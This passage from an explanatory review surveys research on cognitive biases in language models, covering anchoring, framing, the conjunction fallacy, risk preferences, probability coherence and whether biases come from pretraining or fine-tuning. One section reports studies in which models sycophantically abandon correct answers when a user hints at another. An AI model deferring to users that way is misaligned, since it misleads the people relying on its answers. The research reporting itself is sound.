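The reversals also appeared in models without reasoning, so reasoning did not cause them. As Claude and GPT-5.1 used more tokens, their average scores became slightly more negative. For framing, a negative score means that the models were still sensitive to wording that should not matter, but responded to it in the opposite way from people. Someone who checked only for the human bias would have missed this.

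Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning may have taught models to overcorrect. A model that has learned to choose the option with the highest expected value could look like the reverse of a loss-averse person. The experiment cannot confirm this, and five scenarios per bias are too few to say much about most of the individual biases. The models also reasoned only briefly, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. More reasoning or stronger models might give different results.

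Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. Kraishan's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, and one in which the bias persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor. In Kraishan's own test, asking the models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring by 0.015, or less than a tenth. The reduction appeared in all five scenarios but was not statistically significant.

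A model can do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and still show other biases. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Jev answered all nine reflection problems correctly in each of 500 trials. In the same study, Jev chose a sentence for shoplifting after reading the total of two dice. Its average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice totaled 3 and 6.55 months when they totaled 9. Legal professionals in an earlier experiment gave 5.28 and 7.81 months for the same totals. Jev's shift was in the same direction but only about an eighth as large.

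More reasoning can also make models less susceptible to one influence and more susceptible to another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI shoppers each choose one product from each of six categories in a simulated grocery store. The shoppers ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set high. Some found a product already selected, and others saw a cue about what other people had chosen. With more reasoning, the preselected products had less influence on average, but the cues about other people had more.

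This result is understandable, because a shop's preselection is a poor reason to buy a product, while other customers' choices may reveal something about its quality. A shopper who looks for reasons will find a better one in those choices. The effect of preselection fell mainly in the larger models, and the effect of social cues rose mainly in the smaller ones.

### When logic and everyday judgment disagree

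If people's good judgments and fallacies come from the same process, training a model not to use that process should also make it lose some of the good judgments. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) studied inferences where textbook logic and ordinary usage give different answers. Their results are relevant to this prediction, although they did not set out to test it.

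For example, someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" will conclude that cake is allowed. This does not follow in standard logic, where the sentence is true even if only fruit is allowed. But a host who said it and then refused to serve cake would have misled the guest. Other conclusions sound absurd but are logically valid. In a standard logic of obligation, "You are obliged to tell the truth" implies "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie".

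The team wrote 20 problems for each of ten types of inference, and asked four reasoning models and three others whether each conclusion followed. The other three also wrote out their reasoning, but their developers had not trained them specifically as reasoning models. The table shows how often the answers agreed with everyday judgment on seven of the ten types.

| Inference | Everyday judgment | Textbook logic | Reasoning models | Other models, with written reasoning |
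|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining; if it rains, the ground is wet; so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| It is raining; so it is raining and cold | No | No | 100% | 88% |
| You may have cake or fruit; so you may have cake | Yes | No | 36% | 80% |
| You may take the train; so you may also not take it | Yes | No | 16% | 38% |
| It might be raining; so it might not be raining | Yes | No | 3% | 42% |
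| You must tell the truth; so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes | 13% | 50% |
| 2 + 2 is not 5; so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | No | Yes | 1% | 40% |

Reasoning models did very well when logic and everyday judgment agreed, and usually gave the logical answer when the two conflicted. Model size or general ability cannot easily explain this, because the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 performed differently despite having the same pretraining. On the two question types where logic permits an absurd conclusion, the non-reasoning Qwen3 agreed with everyday judgment 67 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the reasoning version. For OLMo, the figures were 42.5 and 22.5 percent. These differences must have come from later training.

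Writing out the reasoning does not explain it either, since both versions did that. Among the non-reasoning models, writing out steps lowered agreement with everyday judgment from 95 to 80 percent on the cake problem, making answers more logical, but raised agreement from 3 to 50 percent on the problem about telling the truth or lying.

The models also followed instructions to use formal logic more reliably than instructions to follow everyday usage. When told to use strict logic, all four reasoning models gave the logical answer to more than 90 percent of the problems where logic and everyday usage disagree. The two OpenAI models in the test, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still gave the logical answer about half the time when told to answer as people naturally would.

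The cake problem resembles the ace-and-queen problem, because both depend on what people take "or" to mean in conversation. A reader who insists on its logical meaning avoids the card fallacy but also misses what the host meant. This fits the idea that some fallacies and some good judgments have a common source, but supports it only indirectly, because Ozeki and colleagues did not test the card problem on the same models. They also took their everyday answers from research in logic and linguistics rather than from a new group of people. And a model might reasonably treat "does this follow?" as a request for strict logic.

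### Training on answers that a program can check

If 60 percent of writers answer the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball costs 10 cents, an ideal pretrained model also gives that answer 60 percent of the time. Developers often train reasoning models further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely.

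Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is then the probability of answering correctly, which is highest when the model always says 5 cents. The reward doesn't depend on how many people say 10 cents. Matching a common human mistake helps a model during pretraining but lowers its reward at this later stage. Starting training with human text therefore doesn't mean that the finished model reasons as people do.

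Pretraining still matters because a model can be rewarded only for something it tries. If it solves a problem on one attempt in 20, then 16 independent attempts have about a 56 percent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If it never solves the problem, it gets no reward of this kind to learn from. Human text supplies many of the methods that the model tries, including careful ones that people know but often don't use.

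The reward also applies only where there is an answer to check. That covers much of mathematics and science, where extra reasoning clearly helps. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures showing that a small Qwen3 model scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off. No program can check an answer about how long a shoplifter's sentence should be or whether a manager should abandon a project. Training on checkable problems may change a model's answers to such questions, but only as a side effect.

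This could explain why models improved so much on trick arithmetic while anchoring persisted. It could also explain their preference for formal logic, which Ozeki and colleagues attribute to the mathematical and scientific problems used in training. But none of these studies varied the reward alone. ChatGPT's improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test may have come from human ratings instead. Kraishan found anchoring in models without extended reasoning too.

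None of this refutes Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's claim about training on ordinary human text, since rewarding correct answers is a different kind of training. But it does show that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof like this gives little evidence about quick judgments, where there may be no time to work through the steps and no way to check the answer.

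## Gambles and probability judgments: human-like choices, more rational beliefs

The choice between $500 and a coin flip for $1,000 has no correct answer for a program to check, because it depends on what a person wants. Economists treat such choices as a matter of preferences, and questions such as the chance that a fair coin lands heads as a matter of beliefs. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put classic questions of both kinds to 12 language models and found that newer and larger models made more human-like choices but gave more rational answers about probability.

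The team tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 and the other eleven from 2023 and 2024, so all are long out of date. None was a reasoning model.

Six questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs, mostly in the wording psychologists had used with people. Each model answered every question 100 times. Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people's answers are), or "other". In the counts below, a model's answer to a question is human-like or rational if most of its 100 answers were of that type.

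### The paired gamble

One of the preference questions, from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, consists of two choices. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second.

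| | Start with $1,000, choose between gains | Start with $2,000, choose between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1,000 + 500 = $1,500 | 2,000 − 500 = $1,500 |
| Gamble | $2,000 or $1,000, equally likely | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |

The two choices are the same once the starting money is included. In expected utility theory, the economists' standard account of rational choice, a person assigns a value u to each final amount and picks the option with the higher average value. Taking the safe option in the first choice means that

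u(1,500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000)

Taking the gamble in the second means that u(1,500) is less than the same sum, so no values can satisfy both choices. A person should play safe both times or gamble both times, depending on whether they dislike or enjoy risk.

Kahneman and Tversky explain these choices by proposing that people judge gains and losses from their starting point, and that each further dollar gained or lost matters less. Gaining $1,000 feels less than twice as good as gaining $500, so people prefer the sure gain. Losing $1,000 also feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, so they prefer the gamble when facing a loss.

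GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the pair of answers typical of humans in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the safe option both times in all 100. Both choices appeared in the same prompt, so the models could have compared them, but the prompt included an instruction to treat each one as completely separate.

Bini and colleagues counted playing safe twice as rational but gambling twice as "other", although expected utility theory allows both.

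### Opposite trends

Claude 2, the oldest of the three Anthropic models, gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions. The newer but small Claude 3 Haiku gave human-like answers to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Google's more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

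The same pattern held across the four companies. The newer large models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than the older models on preference questions, and 33 points less often on belief questions. Compared with the smaller models, the large ones gave rational answers about 33 points less often on preference questions and 24 points more often on belief questions. They also gave human-like answers on preference questions about 22 points more often than the smaller models, but this difference was not statistically significant.

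The average hides large differences between questions. The table shows how often the four large models gave the usual human answer.

| Preference question | Usual human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paired gamble | Safe with gains, gamble with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| An even chance to win $110 or lose $100 | Turn it down | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
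| A 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, first as gains, then as losses | Gamble for the gain, accept the sure loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a calculator | Go if it costs $15, not if it costs $125 | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A bet on an urn with a known or unknown mix of colours | Known mix, whichever colour wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 now or $110 a day later | Take $100 today, but wait the extra day if both dates are a month away | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

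None of these models showed people's habit of buying both lottery tickets and insurance, which was the subject of the third question in the table. With only six questions, replacing one or two could change the trend noticeably. The comparison by size is also doubtful for OpenAI's models, because the team treated GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the model scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

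Bini and colleagues also ran two experiments that were closer to real financial tasks. In one, models looked at charts of random series and forecast the next values. Each series followed the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ is the share of one value that carries over to the next and ε is random noise. People tend to overestimate ρ, expecting an unusually high value to last longer than it does. So did the small models, but the large models' forecasts for the next value were close to correct. This supports the trend in beliefs, and the models could not have memorised the answers because the series were newly generated. The large models still overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead.

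The other experiment gives weaker support for the trend in preferences. Models were given price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching returns on a chart are high. Bini and colleagues report that large models were more human-like than small ones. But their published coefficients for the main measure add up to slightly less than zero for the large models from OpenAI and Google, which is the opposite direction from people. Only Claude 3 Opus has a total clearly above zero.

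### Is a human-like risk preference a fallacy?

A characteristic human fallacy is a specific wrong answer, but neither choice in the paired gamble is wrong by itself, since both leave a person with $1,500 on average. If there is a mistake, it is switching between them.

Even the switch can be defended, because losing $500 may hurt in a way that failing to win $500 does not, and a person may reasonably care about that as well as about the final amount. The two choices are then consistent with what the person wants, and they conflict only with a theory in which final wealth is all that matters.

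The usual reply is that such a person can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone holds the gamble, and a seller describes both it and the sure $1,500 as gains. The person pays $1 to swap the gamble for the sure $1,500. The seller then describes the same two options as losses, and the person pays another $1 to swap back. The person now holds the original gamble and has $2 less, although this only happens to someone who doesn't notice the trick.

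Other preference questions raise the same difficulty. In the urn question, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. All four large models chose the known urn when red paid $20, and again when black did. If those choices revealed beliefs, the expected numbers of red and black balls in the second urn would both have to be below 50, which is impossible because they must add up to 100. But a dislike of unknown odds also explains the choices, without any false belief.

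Turning down an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 can be rational too. If u is the logarithm of a person's total wealth w, a common choice, the person should accept the bet only if (w + 110)(w − 100) > w², which means w must be more than $1,100. The question doesn't include the person's wealth.

It is easier to argue that changing a choice is a mistake when both descriptions refer to exactly the same event. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other version described the safe option as 400 people dying for certain. Everyone's starting point is the same in both versions.

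When given no other information, all six models chose the safe option less often if the wording described losses. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 50 in the original human experiment, according to figures in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. Chandramouli and Gernand treat the safe option as a preference, not a correct answer, and see a problem only in the wording changing the choice. The gap shrank in every model that could first read two short descriptions of the options' costs, risks and other features. However, most of those descriptions gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the models may have become more cautious instead of less sensitive to wording.

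A model's preferences are therefore weaker evidence than its beliefs about whether mostly correct text can teach a fallacy. Text about probability can contain more correct answers than wrong ones, but the question of whether to gamble may have no correct answer, so a model that learns people's tastes has not necessarily learned a mistake.

### Two conjectures about the trends

Bini and colleagues conjecture an explanation for each trend. Preferences may have become more human-like partly because developers relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Beliefs may have become more rational partly because more training data and computing power helped models find the correct statistical answer.

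The team tested neither idea. It lists all 12 models, including the older and smaller ones, as trained on human feedback. So the first idea can be right only if the newer and larger models had more of this training or responded to it more strongly.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide some evidence against this conjecture. They compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. For some openly available models, they also examined versions saved after each stage of later training. They found no systematic effect from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This weakens the conjecture without refuting it, because the conjecture concerns a different training method and the models were different too.

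Training for mathematical reasoning made a much larger difference. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with always taking the higher expected payoff, while the conversational models' choices correlated at less than 0.5. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42, and the reasoning models were the least human-like. More capable models therefore do not necessarily have more human-like preferences. Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people depart strongly from expected payoffs, so the contrast is sharper than it would be on ordinary choices.

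Copying from articles about these problems could also produce both trends. Articles about the Linda problem usually explain why "bank teller" is the right answer. Articles about the paired gamble are more likely to report what most people choose, since neither option is right by itself. A model that learned both kinds of article better would become more rational about Linda and more human-like about the gamble, even if nothing else in its training changed. The forecasts of random series need another explanation, since no article contains the answers.

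One of Bini and colleagues' results fits this account. They gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to act as rational investors and avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions most closely related to those findings, rational answers fell by 29 points compared with a prompt that only told the models to be rational investors. Human-like answers rose by about 20 points, though the evidence for that increase was weaker. Yechiam and Tarabeih had also found that models copied loss aversion from texts that described it as a bias. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that the extra information overloaded the models. A detailed procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help either, but its effects were not statistically significant, so the summary's length alone may not explain the drop in rational answers.

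### Do newer models' probabilities fit together?

Researchers can test beliefs without famous puzzles by asking a model for several related probabilities and checking whether they agree. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this in October 2026 with seven recent models. The test uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the event, z is a possible state of something unknown, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z holds.

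One problem asks whether an invented textile plant will close. A newspaper has reported that it won't, but the newspaper may be careful or careless. From the records in the prompt, the chance that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

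Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Potash then measured inconsistency as the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its other probabilities. The gap is in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 percent, and a gap of 0.1 near 50 percent is about 2.5 percentage points.

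| Model | Average size of gap | Average direction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Models that reasoned more did not tend to have smaller gaps, and neither did the same model when it reasoned for longer on a reworded version of the same question.

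Some of the inconsistency was random. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of each gap remained after allowing for wording. GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Four other models had gaps that persisted across wordings, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were small.

The persistent errors did not follow one pattern, though such errors could be a sign of a human fallacy. The largest gaps appeared on claims that are true only if each of several parts is true. A direct answer that is too high compared with the parts would resemble the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to answer too high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to answer too low. Potash suggests that the errors come from each model's own training rather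 than a shared rule of thumb.

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, though within every model larger gaps went with larger errors. The test cannot show that these models are more rational than people, because it has no human comparison and compares the models on only 90 problems of this kind. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a more direct comparison, a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of its judgments and people broke it in 58.5 percent of theirs.

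### When a famous problem hides the error

All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested solved the Linda problem in all 100 runs. The wording was almost identical to the 1983 original, so the models may have recognised it. The decision model Jev shows how misleading such a result can be.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Jev judged whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs of the standard version and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version. Swapping the order of the answers did not change its choices. On the edited version, Jev gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3 percent and its confidence score averaged about 95 percent, so neither its consistency nor its confidence indicated the error.

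Because 500 runs of one problem test only one example of the conjunction rule, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each one 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54 percent of these runs, slightly worse than guessing at random between the two answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. On two others, the order of the answers determined whether it was always right or always wrong.

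The researchers point out that these results do not prove that Jev had memorised the standard problem. It also got eleven unfamiliar scenarios right every time, so familiarity cannot be the only thing that matters. The wording of the edited version may have been unusually misleading. But either problem alone would have given a poor estimate of how well Jev applies the rule, because it scored perfectly on the standard version and zero on the edited one.

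Jev's response to gain and loss wording also changed with the scenario. In the standard problem, describing outcomes as losses raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 points, the same direction as in people. In an edited scenario, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. Several models also showed a reversed framing effect in Kraishan's new management scenarios. Familiar problems may therefore make models look more human-like in their preferences as well as more rational in their beliefs. However, Chandramouli and Gernand found a framing effect in the same direction as in people when they used stories about storms and wildfires, although these kept the standard problem's structure and its figure of 600.

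Newer models may also do better on Bini and colleagues' belief questions partly because they have usually trained on more text and may know more of the classic answers. They would then appear more rational even if they were no better at handling unfamiliar problems. The forecasting experiment and Potash's invented cases avoid this problem. In the first, small models did worse than large ones of the same period, and in the second, Claude Haiku 5.5 was less consistent than the larger Claude Opus 5.5. But neither test included an older generation of models, so they don't show whether newer models handle unfamiliar problems better.

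A memorised answer can also cause an error, as with the altered riddles in the previous section. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem in which the description says that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is plainly right. A model that repeats the famous answer, "bank teller", is wrong but hasn't committed the conjunction fallacy. Researchers who count only wrong answers could mistake this error for a human bias.

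Using many new problems reduces both risks. Asking about each statement separately makes the test even harder, because a model that sees "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" side by side can tell that one contains the other. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses newly invented people, such as Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. In one conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 percent chance that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. To obey the conjunction rule, it must give at least a 2 percent chance that he drives a long-haul truck when asked about that alone.

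## Swapped fine-tuning data: tracing biases to pretraining

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a bias or only brought out one the model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by fine-tuning two pretrained models, each on its own usual data and on the other's. Biases that come from the fine-tuning data should move with the data, while biases that come from pretraining should stay with the model.

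### Measuring a bias

In the anchoring example, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company deciding how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The control prompt includes the question, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt includes the same question, preceded by one about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The number is irrelevant, so an unbiased model should give about the same answer to both prompts.

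If a₁ is the answer to the control prompt and a₂ the answer to the treatment prompt, the bias score is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ max(a₁, a₂)

As in Kraishan's score, the factor k makes the score positive when the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's. Here k is −1 because a high anchor pulls people's answers up. A model that chooses 50 percent without the anchor and 70 percent with it scores −1 × (50 − 70) ÷ 70, or about 0.29.

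The study measures 30 of its 32 biases this way, with 200 management scenarios per bias and five versions of each scenario. For the other two, the score is the difference between how often a model chooses a particular answer under treatment and under control. One of these is the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but they also prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both chances in the first by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both.

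The other is a content effect called belief bias. The "belief-valid" score is how often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions, minus how often it accepts valid arguments made of nonsense words. The "belief-invalid" score is how often it rejects invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, minus how often it rejects invalid arguments made of nonsense words.

### Fine-tuning can raise or lower a bias

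Two years earlier, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Instructed to Bias* that fine-tuning usually made models more biased. On the certainty effect, the pretrained versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B scored 0.00, 0.09 and 0.03, while versions fine-tuned on instructions scored 0.24, 0.17 and 0.29. A later GPT-3 model that was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. The team concluded that these methods introduce biases or amplify existing ones.

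OLMo-7B, an openly documented model from 2024, did not fit this pattern. The 2025 study compares it with T5-11B, an older Google model.

| Model | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, pretrained | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, fine-tuned | −0.32 | 0.53 | −0.13 |

Fine-tuning raised T5's belief-valid score by about half a point and lowered OLMo's by about a third. OLMo's negative score means it accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid nonsense arguments, the reverse of the human bias. This may be because fine-tuning made OLMo more likely to call any argument about real things invalid. That would lower its belief-valid score and raise its belief-invalid score even if believability had no effect on its answers.

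The two models had different fine-tuning data as well as different pretraining, so either could explain the contrast.

### Three random seeds

Chance also affects fine-tuning. A number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the seed.

Some biases varied a great deal between seeds. OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test did.

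Averaging the three runs gave steadier bias scores. Across the 32 biases, these averages correlated at 0.49 with the original fine-tuned OLMo's scores and at 0.59 with the original fine-tuned T5's. These correlations are moderate, so the new models reproduced the originals' overall pattern but not every individual bias. Researchers who measure only one fine-tuned model, once, could easily mistake chance variation in training for a property of the model.

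### Trading instruction data

The team then swapped the two models' instruction data. T5's usual dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. OLMo's, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. Fine-tuning each model on each dataset with three seeds produced 12 new models.

The clearest result for a recognised fallacy is the average belief-valid score:

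| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the fine-tuning data moved the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while changing the pretrained model moved it by about 0.3. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones. The certainty effect was less consistent, with both positive and negative scores among the T5 models.

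To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues combined each model's 32 scores into a bias vector. Models with similar biases have vectors that are close together. The team grouped the models first by pretraining and then by instruction data, and measured which grouping separated the vectors better.

One of the measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group, its silhouette is

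(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Share of variation explained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | about 20% |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | about 13% |
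| By an algorithm that was not told either | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 | about 19% |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | about 9% |

The last column follows from another measure in the study, the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them.

Grouping the models by pretraining separated them better than grouping them by instruction data, and about as well as an algorithm that looks for two compact groups. The groupings by pretraining and by the algorithm were significantly better than chance, but the grouping by instruction data was not. The pretraining groups still overlapped heavily, with a silhouette of 0.104. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, and most of the variation in their biases had other sources, including the random seed. With separate scores for each scenario,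 about 6,000 numbers per model, the silhouettes were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their comparison supports the claim that pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning in general has little effect. Google's own fine-tuned T5 had a belief-valid score of 0.50, while the team's versions, trained on a sample of the same data, averaged 0.10. To save computing power, the team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model. These changes, together with chance, moved the score by 0.40, more than replacing the pretrained model did.

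Later training can matter even more in recent models. In the earlier comparison of logic with everyday judgment, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 gave very different answers despite having the same pretraining.

### The check on Llama 2 and Mistral

A further check used six models that other groups had trained with full fine-tuning. Three were based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and their instruction data was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data.

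This helps because Llama 2 and Mistral have similar designs and both learned to predict the next piece of text, whereas OLMo and T5 differ in both respects. It also avoids the shortcuts the team took in its own fine-tuning. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretraining would come out best by chance one time in ten. The result agrees with the main experiment but could not have been statistically significant on its own.

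### Why a bias can seem to appear during fine-tuning

The 2023 and 2025 findings are compatible if pretraining gives a model a tendency that fine-tuning brings out. Itzhak and colleagues call this tendency a latent bias. On their account, T5 and OLMo already differed before fine-tuning, but the difference hardly showed in their answers.

A score near zero is weak evidence that a pretrained model is unbiased, because a model that ignores the question also scores zero. In the 2023 study, the original GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option in the decoy problems, whatever the options were. When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated example questions in the prompt to show the format, the pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's score without examples. The other pretrained models they tested this way still scored low, so an unfamiliar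 format does not explain every low score.

Research on a different bias shows how much the format can matter. Models often abandon a correct answer when a user adds something like "I think the answer is B." In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found that four of five pretrained models switched answers less than 5 percent as often as their fine-tuned counterparts (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*). They attributed the behaviour largely to fine-tuning.

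In October, three of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They point out that most pretrained models rarely answer correctly when a question is in chat format, so a hint has few correct answers to change. When the questions were in plain text, pretrained models often followed the hint. Fine-tuning significantly reduced this behaviour in four of six model families and increased it in one.

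A pretrained Llama model fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing such hints, gave in to them as often in chat format as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The 200 conversations did not teach this behaviour directly, so the pretrained model must already have had most of what it needed. For the parts of the model most responsible for the behaviour, copying the pretrained weights into a fine-tuned model also made little difference to how often it gave in.

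Later training still affected the biases. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, so rewarding correct answers does not remove every bias. However, following a hint is not one of the classic fallacies, and it can be reasonable when the user has information the model lacks.

Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more may also depend on the bias. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, after each stage of its training. They then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model showed strong preferences that survived the new settings on 9.8 percent of the questions after pretraining and 12.6 percent at the end of training.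 Preferences that depended on the original wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. These questions have no wrong answers, but the results suggest that a test with only one wording may exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes a model's lasting tendencies.

Even the effect of human ratings can depend on pretraining. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to fine-tune another model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, reward models built on different pretrained models still favoured different values after training on more than 630,000 preference judgments.

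### What "from pretraining" leaves open

Pretraining involves more than the text a model is trained on. OLMo learned to predict the next piece of text, while T5 learned to fill in missing stretches, and the two models differ in design and size. Any of these differences could have produced their different biases. Itzhak and colleagues considered training the same model on different texts but judged it too expensive.

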